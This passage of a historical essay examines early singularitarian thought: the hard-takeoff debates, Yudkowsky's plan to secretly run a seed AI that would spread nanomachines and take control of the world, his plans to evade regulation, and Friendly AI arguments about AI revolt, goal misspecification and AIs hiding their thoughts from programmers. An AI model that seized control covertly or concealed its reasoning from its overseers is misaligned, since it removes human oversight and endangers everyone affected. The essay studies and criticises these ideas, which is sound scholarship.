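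Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, a view that contradicted Yudkowsky's hope that intelligence would lead a machine to the good. But Bostrom could not see why anyone would choose to build such a machine. He admitted that a machine might acquire unintended values, but passed over this quickly because it would take "a serious mistake".

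### A surge or a singularity

More and Hanson accepted that superhuman intelligence would probably come, but doubted that it would change everything at once. More pointed out that the world's many humans had not yet worked out how to make anyone much smarter. He saw no reason for an AI with human-level intelligence to do better, even if it thought faster. It would still have to wait for experiments to finish, raise money, and work with people and companies that moved at their usual speed. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged that he could be wrong.

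Hanson attacked the feedback loop itself. Suppose an engineer can make itself 1% more productive, and the first such improvement takes a month. If the next improvement is equally hard, the engineer finishes it in 1/1.01 months, and the whole series is

$$1 + \frac{1}{1.01} + \frac{1}{1.01^2} + \dots = 101 \text{ months.}$$

Infinitely many improvements would fit into less than nine years. But if each improvement is also 1% harder than the last, every one takes a month and growth stays steady. If difficulty rises faster, progress slows down. Hanson thought rising difficulty was normal, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early. Computers had made chip designers far more productive without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design.

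Hanson made the same objection to "Staring into the Singularity". In one passage, Yudkowsky imagined computers as intelligent as people taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson doubted that anyone would expect doubling the number of chip researchers next year to halve the time needed for the next doubling. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage only to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was implausible as a real scenario. He said it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing, and gains in intelligence rather than just speed.

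Finney suggested that computers might eventually have billions of times the problem-solving power of humanity, and that laboratories would then produce inventions faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put to use. He estimated that even if total computing power drove growth, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. At the time, the world economy took roughly two decades to double, so growth at Hanson's rate would still be by far the fastest in history.

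### Why Yudkowsky thought the others lacked imagination

Yudkowsky thought that More in particular had underestimated how unlike a human an AI would be. More's superintelligence is in effect a brilliant new colleague who has to find funding and get along with everyone else. Yudkowsky replied in his own comment for the debate that people imagining an unfamiliar future carry over assumptions from the world they know. Those assumptions have causes, such as human evolution or the limited abilities of the people involved. He considered a claim about a superintelligence sound only if it would still hold for a mind that started as a blank slate.

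Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, which would not need to start at human level because it would repeatedly improve its own design. More had remarked that human scientists had failed to make themselves much smarter, but a program may be able to rewrite its own code, which a scientist cannot do with her brain. Yudkowsky expected the final stage of improvement to take perhaps a fraction of a second. Hanson objected that this relied on a few big insights, whereas progress in AI seemed to need a great many small ones, which take years of reading and experience to collect.

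Both men had a point. A program's ability to edit itself removes one obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will know what to change. Yudkowsky was confident that it would, but he gave little argument for this. He told the list he thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. He also wrote a long technical design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and based the forecasts in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) on it.

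Vinge declined to defend a single scenario. When asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff first, a leap to superintelligence in a very short time. He ranked second a future with no singularity because nobody learns to manage complex software. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow superhuman minds. Yudkowsky summed up the two weeks of discussion in a parody of the King James Bible, in which the economist sees an economic event, the nanotechnologist sees a nanotechnological one, and each trusts his own field above all others. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments, but not Yudkowsky's.

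### Nanotechnology and the fear of extinction

Extropians who feared human extinction in these years worried mainly about nanotechnology, the proposal to build things atom by atom with molecular machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which More put on his reading list. Drexler promised cheap goods and cures for ageing, but he also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and destroy all life, and he suggested automated defences against them. *Extropy* later ran a forum on "nanarchy", or automated police and defence systems, with Drexler, Hanson, Finney and Szabo among the contributors. The subject was awkward for people who distrusted central control, because a defence against runaway machines may fail unless it covers the whole world.

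This fear could also be a reason to hurry. In the 1998 debate Yudkowsky described a period before the singularity, possibly a generation long, in which the danger of war with nanotechnology "makes nuclear annihilation look sane". Racing straight to superintelligent AI would avoid that period. He therefore argued for speed partly on grounds of safety, but his argument depended on his belief that a superintelligence would act well, or would have compelling reasons if it killed everyone. Without that belief, the plan replaces one risk of extinction with another. The science-fiction writer David Brin gave a related reason to hope for a singularity. He wrote that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to ever smaller groups, so humanity needed to grow wiser quickly to survive.

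Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, was less worried that one group would use such a technology to rule the rest. The United States had built nuclear weapons first and still could not stop others from getting them. He expected that rivals and early prototypes would likewise surround any inventor of nanotechnology or superintelligence. If he was right, a single conqueror would be less likely, but more people would own self-copying machines and might release them.

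### A more respectable transhumanism

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce, who wanted to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted transhumanism to be more mature and academically respectable than it usually was on the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom wrote a Transhumanist FAQ with contributions from more than fifty people.

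At about the same time, More was softening his own language. In the new version of his principles, *The Extropian Principles: A Transhumanist Declaration* (More, 1998), "Boundless Expansion" became "Perpetual Progress" and "Dynamic Optimism" became "Practical Optimism". One member, dismayed to lose phrases he had been "chanting over the years", posted a complaint in capital letters, *v2.5 vs v3.0*.

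The new association differed from the Extropians in politics as well as tone. The Transhumanist Declaration, which its members drew up in 1998, endorsed no party or political programme. It called for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions about new technology, whereas More had trusted markets. It said it would be tragic if needless prohibitions kept people from the benefits of technology, and also if intelligent life died out in a disaster or war involving advanced technology.

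## The plan to build superintelligence first, 1999 to 2001

The 1998 debate settled nothing about the singularity and produced no plan to bring one about. Over the next two years Yudkowsky wrote such a plan, drew up principles for the people who would carry it out, and started an institute with two of them. He hoped to finish by 2010 because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology around then and thought only a superintelligence could prevent it.

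### A mailing list without the philosophy

In April 1999 Yudkowsky used *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) to announce a new mailing list to the Extropians. He reported three complaints about the Extropians' list: members rarely discussed what to do now, nobody there had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were bad. The new list would carry project proposals, progress reports, and requests for money and advice. He banned philosophy, ethics, self-improvement and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle", and sent those discussions back to the Extropians. Members could still briefly cite an ethical principle when opposing a specific proposal.

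Yudkowsky approved each member himself. Singularitarians seemed to have plenty of brains but very little money, so he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Enthusiasts with nothing to offer had to meet much stricter standards, and he would remove people who could not spell.

These rules were sensible for a working group, but they also meant that the people most committed to building a superintelligence now talked on a forum where nobody was supposed to ask whether it should be built.

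### Who could be a singularitarian

Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* on 1 January 2000 and revised it in April 2001. In an earlier draft, he had tried to make every principle an exact test that would work even for a singularitarian AI, and had hedged most of them until they were no longer interesting. He kept four as parts of the definition of a singularitarian. The other five describe what he thought most singularitarians believed, and a singularitarian could reject any of them.

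The first of the four principles, Singularity, requires very little agreement about what the future will bring. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expected rapid economic growth to end poverty and someone who expected machines to turn the whole planet into tiny computers should divide their efforts in about the same way. He was more interested in how the idea affects people. He thought that someone who keeps imagining a mind more rational than any human will start correcting their own habits to match.

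Activism required members to work for the singularity, not just expect it. Yudkowsky graded their effort: 25% for helping when a chance came up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. He admitted that for many members activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

Yudkowsky tried to keep out mystics with the principle of Ultratechnology. He described the singularity as "something really cool that happens when we press a button" and said that anyone who wanted to bring about Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. He accepted religious motives as long as they did not affect the engineering. He did not count a new personal philosophy, however brilliant, as greater-than-human intelligence, which he said had to involve better hardware.

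Globalism excluded anyone seeking a private singularity. Yudkowsky imagined a woman who thinks the first person copied into a computer will control everything, and who wants to be that person. He called her a posthumanist, not a singularitarian, although she is trying to create a greater-than-human intelligence. A selfish person could still qualify by being willing to share everyone else's fate. Someone who hoped to become a god had to believe that others could too. Someone who thought the first group to build an AI would control the universe had to be willing to let another singularitarian build it. He compared this to libertarianism, whose supporters, whatever their reasons, want liberty for everybody. He worried that without this rule people with ugly aims would take over the word "singularitarian", and that critics would then be right to call singularitarians Nazis.

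The rule is weaker than it looks. It allows someone to expect the singularity to exterminate humanity as long as she expects to die too. It also does not require the rest of humanity to have agreed to the risk.

### Extinction, authority and other people's inventions

The five descriptive principles give most of the movement's reasons. One of them, Apotheosis, is the hope that every human being will be able to grow in mind and personality without limit and without dying. Yudkowsky wrote that he could look at any suffering person without guilt because he was working to end all suffering permanently. But he conceded that this future might be impossible, and that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people.

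Under "Solidarity", he considered the worst case, in which everyone somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including singularitarians. He wrote that this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be "a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying to create something better seemed to him "significantly less pointless" than dying of old age or in a war. He found it far less attractive than Apotheosis but thought people should consider it, partly because a possibility becomes less frightening once they have faced it.

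The comparison with old age leaves out that people who die of old age usually expect others to go on living, and most care about that a great deal. If humanity went extinct in producing a better mind, that would console only people who value such a mind more than any human future. Moravec did, and Yudkowsky did too at this stage, but he gave no reason to think that all of humanity could be persuaded.

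The principle of Intelligence put clear thinking above every creed, including singularitarianism. Yudkowsky conceded that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be a stupid one. He argued that almost everyone in the past, including his younger self, had got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet discovered the arguments they needed. He assumed the same was still true of him, so he still wanted a greater mind to settle such questions.

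Independence meant treating the singularity as a personal goal that the last surviving singularitarian would keep pursuing alone. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to get something all three want. When a member of the Extropians' list joked in September 2000 that the group should be called "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000), "This is not a cult", and said he had no authority over anyone. He had no formal authority, but he had written the principles and the plan and decided who could join the list.

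Nonsuppression was the rule that singularitarians should not try to stop other people's technology. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet, but he still opposed banning or regulating it. He argued that if every enthusiast tried to suppress the technology he feared most, they would all sabotage one another. A ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and a law against nanotechnology would soon lead to one against AI. He also did not trust himself, or any other human being, to know which research was safe to stop. He made an exception for preventing the spread of a dangerous technology that already existed, such as nuclear weapons.

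### From a programming language to the last program

Yudkowsky had the idea for the plan before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he saw a way to get from a programming language he was designing to a self-improving AI. He had already described the AI itself in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, so he worked backwards from it. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) has these main steps:

1. Programmers write Flare, a language in which programs are easy for other programs to read and annotate.
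2. Volunteers help build Aicore, an open-source AI architecture, much as other volunteers had built the Linux operating system. The first version helps programmers find bugs.
3. Companies adopt Aicore because it makes software cheaper to write. An AI industry grows up around it, and the project reuses the improvements.
4. The AI learns to read and rewrite any program, including its own.
5. A research team turns the best version into a seed AI called Elisson, and explains its whole design to it, including the reasoning behind the design.
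6. The team quietly rents a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars, and runs Elisson on it.

Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. It would then take charge of the project and use a small laboratory in the institute's basement to develop nanotechnology, perhaps in a couple of days. The resulting machines would spread secretly around the world, and the public would find out only when there were enough of them to "disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots". He thought of this as protecting humanity from itself, but it also meant that a machine would take control of the world in secret, with only the assurances of the few people who had built it.

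Little of the technology existed. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he confessed to "aggravated vaporware". His main evidence that a seed AI was possible was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had improved some of its own rules and done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt to build a mind. He found this comforting, because it meant the field had no long record of failure. But it also left him with only one example to learn from, and nobody could examine it because Lenat had not released the code.

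### Money, secrecy and the law

A nonprofit would coordinate the plan. Yudkowsky estimated that it would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to survive three years. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion it would definitely reach the singularity, possibly before nanotechnology arrived. He doubted that small donations would ever matter much, so he wanted to make the project the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires.

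He was afraid of those donors too. In what he called his nightmare, the seed AI is ready to run and the directors turn out to be rich people who liked the idea but never really believed in it. They lose their nerve, or insist on adding "unworkable Asimov Laws". He therefore wanted the engineers to decide what goals the AI should have. Because the code would be open, they could take it and leave if the directors interfered. He rejected a vote, even by the whole planet, because he considered these ultimately engineering questions. But it doesn't follow from engineers knowing best how to give a machine a goal that they would also know best which goal everyone else should have to live with.

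He thought the safest path depended on hardly anyone outside the technology world hearing about the singularity, and he did not expect that to last. He thought articles for newcomers should leave out the most alarming parts without saying anything that would later look like a lie. For example, they could promise help from greater minds without mentioning that those minds might take the solar system apart.

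He expected some governments to object, and planned to oppose regulation or, if that failed, to evade it. The project would keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or China. If a government banned AI research, contributors could work in secret and submit encrypted code anonymously. He hoped these preparations would convince legislators that a ban was pointless.

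Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race. If nanotechnology came first, some people might survive in self-sufficient stations in space. If a nuclear war set civilization back by decades, a store of AI research in Australia might help the survivors win the next time.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded it, according to the encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, who had not wanted to run an organization, became its research fellow. When the institute obtained charitable status, he announced in a notice published by the Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that its long-term purpose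 was to "directly implement" the singularity.

The new institute dropped most of the plan almost immediately. Yudkowsky now believed that a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had thought, so a private team could build it without open-source volunteers or an AI industry. He kept the earlier route as a fallback. The change should have made the work faster and easier to keep secret. It also removed a safeguard, because he had counted on open code to let the engineers leave a bad board, and outsiders could have inspected the code too.

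Other singularitarians shared his impatience. The *Singularitarian FAQ*, edited by Worley, reported that they expected the singularity at any time up to about 2030, and that most would take its failure to arrive by then as a sign of some great disaster. It described the chances of the singularity going wrong as "currently seen as high". Worley still rejected delay, because he expected the same research to bring the singularity closer and make it safer.

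### The argument for haste

In the 1998 debate Yudkowsky had argued for reaching superintelligence before a nanotechnological war, and in the plan he added dates. He estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort and no other breakthrough came first. He put AI at 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers at 2040. Drexler had predicted nanotechnology for 2015, but after several laboratory advances and large new investments, Yudkowsky moved his own middle estimate to 2010 or earlier. He thought a determined project might bring AI forward by ten years, but that nobody could bring mind-copying forward by thirty. He therefore set the target at 2010 and preferred 2005.

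He believed that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He pictured governments racing to develop these weapons, using them for blackmail, and losing them to thieves and rebels. He based his most important deadline on the prospect of such a war, but admitted that he found it hard to imagine the actual steps, or to find anyone who had described them.

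Yudkowsky also had to explain why AI should come before nanotechnology when both were dangerous. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the institute's first long work on making an AI beneficial, he argued that an AI can have a conscience and help with other problems, so success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

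Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that building an AI now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that success ends all other dangers. Humanity then has a 70% chance of surviving. Suppose instead that people wait ten years and run a 5% risk of a fatal war in each of them. Their chance of getting through the wait is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Even if the AI they eventually build is perfectly safe, waiting gives them 60% against 70%, so they should hurry. But if the yearly risk is only 1%, and ten years of research cuts the risk from AI to 10%, the result is

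$$0.99^{10} \times 0.90 \approx 0.81,$$

and waiting is clearly better. The table gives the chance of survival after a ten-year wait for other combinations. Each figure should be compared with the 70% for building now.

| Yearly risk of war while waiting | Later AI is perfectly safe | Later AI has 10% risk | Later AI has 20% risk | Later AI has 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 81% | 72% | 63% |
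| 2.5% | 78% | 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 5% | 60% | 54% | 48% | 42% |

In the last column, people learn nothing during the ten years, and waiting is always the worse choice. Anyone who favours delay therefore has to explain how people would use the time, while anyone who favours haste has to show that waiting is dangerous. Changing the estimate of that danger from 5% a year to 1% can reverse the conclusion, and nobody in 2000 had a reliable figure for either risk.

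The assumption that a successful AI ends all other dangers matters just as much. If the 5% yearly risk of war continues after people build the AI, then ten years later those who hurried have a 42% chance of still being alive, compared with 60% for those who waited for a perfectly safe AI. The plan therefore needed an AI that would disarm the whole world, not just a clever adviser.

Yudkowsky's older argument from daily deaths also favours haste. At 150,000 a day, a ten-year delay means about 550 million deaths. In the case where waiting gives an 81% chance of success, the expected number saved is about 4.4 billion of the six billion people alive in 2000, compared with 4.2 billion if the project hurried. The deaths during the delay reduce the advantage of waiting but don't eliminate it. Counting future generations would increase that advantage again, since they would lose far more from human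 extinction than from a ten-year delay.

Yudkowsky's own example of choosing between futures has a similar weakness. One action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a singularity. Another has a 20% chance of leading to war and a 45% chance of leading to a singularity. The first is better for someone who cares only about reaching a singularity, but the second is better for someone who mainly wants to avoid war. Yudkowsky thought that life as we know it could end only in self-destruction or in better minds, so he saw a future with neither as just a postponement. But a postponement may be worth a lot to someone who expects to live another forty years.

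He said that he never did this arithmetic, because rough relative sizes were usually enough to give clear advice. He added that people should not use the method at all if small changes in the assumptions altered the advice. The argument for haste does badly by that standard, and he later abandoned it. The deadline also turned out to be wrong, because by 2010 nobody had built the self-copying machines that were supposed to make the war possible. The absence of war alone would prove little, since a 5% yearly risk would still leave a 60% chance of ten years without one.

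### Joy's proposal to stop

In April 2000, between the publication of the principles and the founding of the institute, Bill Joy drew the opposite conclusion from many of the same fears. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had given a short talk on the subject in October 1999, printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The longer version, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), appeared in *Wired*, one of the magazines that Yudkowsky hoped would spread the idea of the singularity.

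Joy dated his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy read a passage in Kurzweil's next book about people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Butler had made much the same point about dependence, but this passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had nearly killed one of Joy's friends. Joy was disturbed to find some merit in it.

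Joy's main argument was that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought individuals and small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone.

Joy therefore proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up its biological weapons and that treaties had followed. He wanted inspections to enforce the limits and a code of ethics that would have scientists refuse forbidden work.

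In May, the Extropy Institute posted a reply on its website. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accused Joy of ignoring earlier thinking about these technologies and called relinquishment unrealistic. Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer a year later in *Creating Friendly AI*. He objected to Joy's use of "we", writing that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it could much more easily end world hunger. He suggested that anyone who thought relinquishment possible should first try to eliminate nuclear weapons worldwide, since they have few civilian uses.

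He accepted that relinquishment might work for something like human cloning, where keeping a technology rare can achieve most of what its opponents want. AI was different, he argued, because a single success anywhere could change everything. If the democracies banned it, computers would keep improving until AI came within reach of uncooperative states, then of small factions, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. A failed ban would also stop academics from studying how to make AI safe and give the lead to secretive groups that were less likely to care. Vinge had given a shorter version of this argument in 1993.

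The objection is strong against a ban that only some countries obey, and Joy's own premises make it stronger. If a few people with the right knowledge can build something in an ordinary laboratory, there is good reason to want it stopped, but inspectors will struggle to find it. His precedent, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, has a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make the weapons. But the treaty did not stop other countries from defending themselves, and most did not conclude that they had to build such weapons first.

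But Yudkowsky wrote as if nobody could stop Moore's law, even though he had worried in the plan that it might stall. Chip factories were becoming more expensive and customers were starting to doubt that they needed faster machines, so he had wanted the AI industry to keep demand strong. If weak demand could slow hardware progress, governments might be able to slow it too.

His best argument against delay was about hardware and does not depend on nanotechnology. Faster computers let less able researchers build an AI, but don't make it easier to build a safe one, so the longer people wait, the more likely it becomes that somebody careless succeeds. This is persuasive if safety research makes little progress in the meantime. If safety research advances faster than hardware, or if hardware slows down, delay helps.

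Yudkowsky also tried to explain why anyone would believe in relinquishment. He thought that people like Joy could not bear any risk of extinction, and so treated small and large risks as equally terrible. They would reject a certain 20% risk in favor of a 5% chance of complete safety and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. That would be a bad choice, because the total risk of the option they preferred is about 86%. But Yudkowsky made up these percentages, and someone who thinks a treaty has an even chance of success, or that the risk from AI is much higher than 20%, can reject haste without making this emotional error.

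### Slowing down without stopping

Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians' list, held a more moderate view than Joy. He thought even a modest chance of catastrophe made building an AI a terrible idea for now, and wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready", but he didn't care about relinquishment. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Keeping AI at bay* (2001) that it was impossible to remove every such risk. He said he had explained why slowing down would increase the risk, and that Leitl should explain in as much detail why it would reduce it.

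Yudkowsky could fairly ask for reasons, but he had no right to make haste the default. His project might kill people who had never heard of it, and anyone proposing such a risk would normally have to justify it first. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he had objected to regulators on the grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process. That objection applies at least as well to a small team planning to run a world-changing program on a rented supercomputer without telling anyone.

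Yudkowsky also considered regulation short of a ban. He expected politicians to demand rules that sounded unbreakable, such as Asimov's, and he doubted a court could tell a safe AI from one that merely had the required features. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write well-organized code. Programmers who understood the idea would do so anyway, and the others would write code that only looked organized.

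Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the neglect of politics a fundamental error in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe singularity, and said nobody had ever managed to. Hibbard answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate AI, but wanted regulation because he thought unsafe AI was very likely without it.

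## Why Friendly AI theory rejected the idea of revolt

Yudkowsky opposed both bans and regulation, so he needed another way to keep a superintelligence from doing harm. He proposed Friendly AI, an AI whose goals keep it beneficial to people however capable it becomes. In a long chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued that a machine turning on its makers was the wrong thing to fear, though films such as *Terminator 2* and *The Matrix* had taught audiences to fear it.

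Yudkowsky's argument starts from evolution. People retaliate, put themselves first, flatter themselves and resent their masters because these tendencies helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Each tendency is a complex adaptation that natural selection assembled over a very long time, so an AI will lack them unless somebody puts them in. People expect to find them anyway because the human brain evolved to predict other minds when all the other intelligent minds were human. Yudkowsky called this mistake anthropomorphism, "the curse of futurists".

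### Punching an AI in the nose

Yudkowsky used retaliation as his test case. When someone punches a person in the nose, the person's adrenaline rises and their fists close before they think. A young AI has no such built-in response, and might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. A slightly more experienced AI might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

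An AI could invent hitting back for itself only if it worked out that a blow was deliberate and that the attacker wanted to hurt it in particular. It would also have to see itself and the attacker as opponents, like chess players, and know that people are less likely to attack those who hit back. Yudkowsky imagined a vandal removing one gigabyte of memory from a traffic-control AI that needs 512. The AI can see that the loss interferes with managing traffic, but it has no obvious reason to see the loss as a personal attack. Even an AI that understood all this would probably find that hitting people did it more harm than good, because onlookers would want to destroy it.

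Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might strike someone if that served its goals, but it would stop when hitting people stopped being useful, whereas a human urge persists. People often objected that, to save time, the AI would turn a useful response into an instinct. Yudkowsky answered that human neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so people need ready-made reactions. A computer that performs billions of steps a second would save perhaps 0.01% to 1% of its reaction time. The instinct would also sometimes make the AI hit people when doing so went against its goals, so the AI would choose not to adopt it.

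That reply suits an AI that examines its own design and decides what to change, which is what Yudkowsky hoped to build. It is less convincing for a system that picks up habits during training, because neither the system nor its makers consider whether each habit's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### Selfishness, self-deception and resentment

Natural selection worked mainly on individuals, so human goals centre on the person who has them. Yudkowsky thought people wrongly assumed that any mind would have self-centred goals. He wrote that a self-centred goal system is "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". A young Friendly AI, asked about its own welfare, would reply, "The welfare of what?" It would have no suppressed self-interest that might later lead it to revolt. Yudkowsky agreed with writers who predicted revolt that trying to keep a selfish superintelligence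 enslaved would be hopeless, and concluded that nobody should build one.

Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that people should treat AIs well so that the AIs will return the favour. Any intelligent machine has a reason to cooperate with people who can help or hurt it, even if it ultimately wants to exterminate them, but that reason disappears once the machine is far more powerful than they are. At best, such an ally might "pension us off" with 1% of what it had and keep the rest of the galaxy. He thought a lasting friendship conditional on good treatment would be no easier to program than an unconditional one, and would be riskier.

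Yudkowsky explained self-deception with four rivals who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would be far better than the others. The fourth says the same but is lying. The third attracts the most supporters, because he can make grand promises and nobody will catch him in a lie. Evolution therefore favours people who honestly overrate themselves, and idealists who gain power often abuse it without noticing. An AI has no such evolutionary history, so Yudkowsky thought it as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in favour of itself. But he thought a malfunctioning AI was more likely to start valuing something inside its own mind, such as an internal signal of success, than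 to start valuing a tadpole.

Resentment has the same kind of origin. Rank in a tribe helped decide who got food and mates, so people evolved to notice exploitation, hate low status and try to replace the chief. Yudkowsky called stories about resentful AIs "outright silly". He guaranteed that even an AI that set out to exterminate humanity would not make a speech saying that humans, like the dinosaurs, had had their time. Čapek, who had rejected the idea of rebellious cogwheels, would have agreed with much of this.

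AI researchers might still recreate human motives by accident if they bred AIs through simulated evolution. Yudkowsky did not plan to do this, and he doubted that it would produce a politician. For that to happen, the AIs would have to compete and cooperate, lie to one another, and have something like a face that gives liars away. If researchers selected AIs only for passing tests, he thought the most likely failure was an AI whose highest goal was "solving the problem placed before it".

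### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

An AI without malice can still kill people. Yudkowsky gives the example of a traffic controller that starts running over pedestrians to speed up traffic because it has never occurred to the machine that this is bad.

In his larger example, somebody asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, and exterminates humanity in the process. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook credits a similar example to Minsky.

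Yudkowsky saw two ways this could happen. In the first, the AI pursues the proof only to help the person who asked for it, but does not look far enough ahead to notice that its method will kill that person. He compared this to putting on your shoes before your socks. He thought programmers could prevent it fairly easily, for example by making the AI think much harder before any action affecting a large amount of matter. An AI clever enough to take the solar system apart would also be clever enough to see that doing so harms people. He expected many harmless mistakes of this kind in the laboratory before a fatal one.

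In the second case, the programmers make the proof the AI's final goal. A mathematician values a proof partly because there are other people to tell about it, and would not kill six billion of them to get it. If the programmers copy only the wish for a proof into the machine, they leave out everything that limited the wish. More intelligence will not help, because the AI may know that people object and still have no goal that makes their objection matter. Yudkowsky thought that only "sheer gibbering stupidity" could lead anyone to build this exact machine, but he saw milder versions of the error everywhere, especially among people who wanted to control AI with a single absolute rule.

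His confidence about early warning is hard to share, because small mistakes help only if the programmers see them. He described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which they do not. In it, an innocent error ruins the AI's goals at a stage when the AI can already hide the problem but cannot yet catch it by itself.

Yudkowsky has kept the main argument. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dismisses both the fear that AIs will take revenge for years of unpaid work and the idea of a machine that carries on with its task without knowing that people wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to understand its instructions very well. Their worry is that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know", which makes the second version of the Riemann story the important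 one.

### Why Yudkowsky objected to restraining AI

The chapter ends by attacking what Yudkowsky called the "adversarial attitude", the habit of treating an AI as an opponent whom people must outwit. He traced it to two kinds of old story. In tales of devils and djinns, a resentful servant understands a wish and deliberately twists the words. In some tales of golems, the servant does not understand, so it keeps polishing the dishes until they are paper-thin. Both kinds of story lead the audience to start thinking of clauses to add to the wish.

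People do not need to attach extra conditions to their own wishes. Someone who decides to cross the street does not worry that he will pave it over by mistake, or spend the rest of his life crossing streets, because he knows why he wanted to cross. Yudkowsky therefore wanted programmers to give the AI whatever in their own minds had produced the wish, including how they judge between moral views, so that it would come to want the same things. He called this "unity of will". He wrote that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", so a programmer who started to think in terms of controlling the AI should lose his licence.

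Yudkowsky supported safeguards and thought a Friendly AI would help to build them, since a programming error or a stray burst of radiation might turn it into something that it would itself consider dangerous. One of his safeguards was that a young AI should never hide its thoughts from its programmers, even if it expected them to panic at what they found, because they would probably be right to panic.

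Yudkowsky's case is strong for a finished superintelligence, which could probably get around any restraint, but weaker for the years before that. Programmers cannot be sure that they have achieved unity of will, and an AI that only seemed Friendly might also agree to safeguards that it expected to escape later. A restraint that would never hold a superintelligence may hold a less capable system long enough for its makers to find their mistake.

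### Singularitarians and revolt writers compared

The revolt writers disagreed among themselves, so the last column of this table gives common positions along with some exceptions.

| | Singularitarians around 2001 | Revolt writers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome wanted | A superintelligence, soon, that frees everyone from death and suffering | Usually a world that people still run, though de Garis wanted godlike machines despite the war he predicted |
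| Source of danger | Goals that the designers got wrong, and rival technologies such as nanotechnology | Machines that resent their makers or seek to rule them, often after human greed or carelessness has given them the chance |
| Remedy | Build the first superintelligence and give it good goals | Limit or destroy the machines, or merge with them as Warwick proposed; some stories offer no remedy |
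| Stopping development | Impossible, and harmful to attempt | Butler's Erewhonians manage it, Čapek's universities ask for limits and fail, and de Garis's Terrans would go to war for it |

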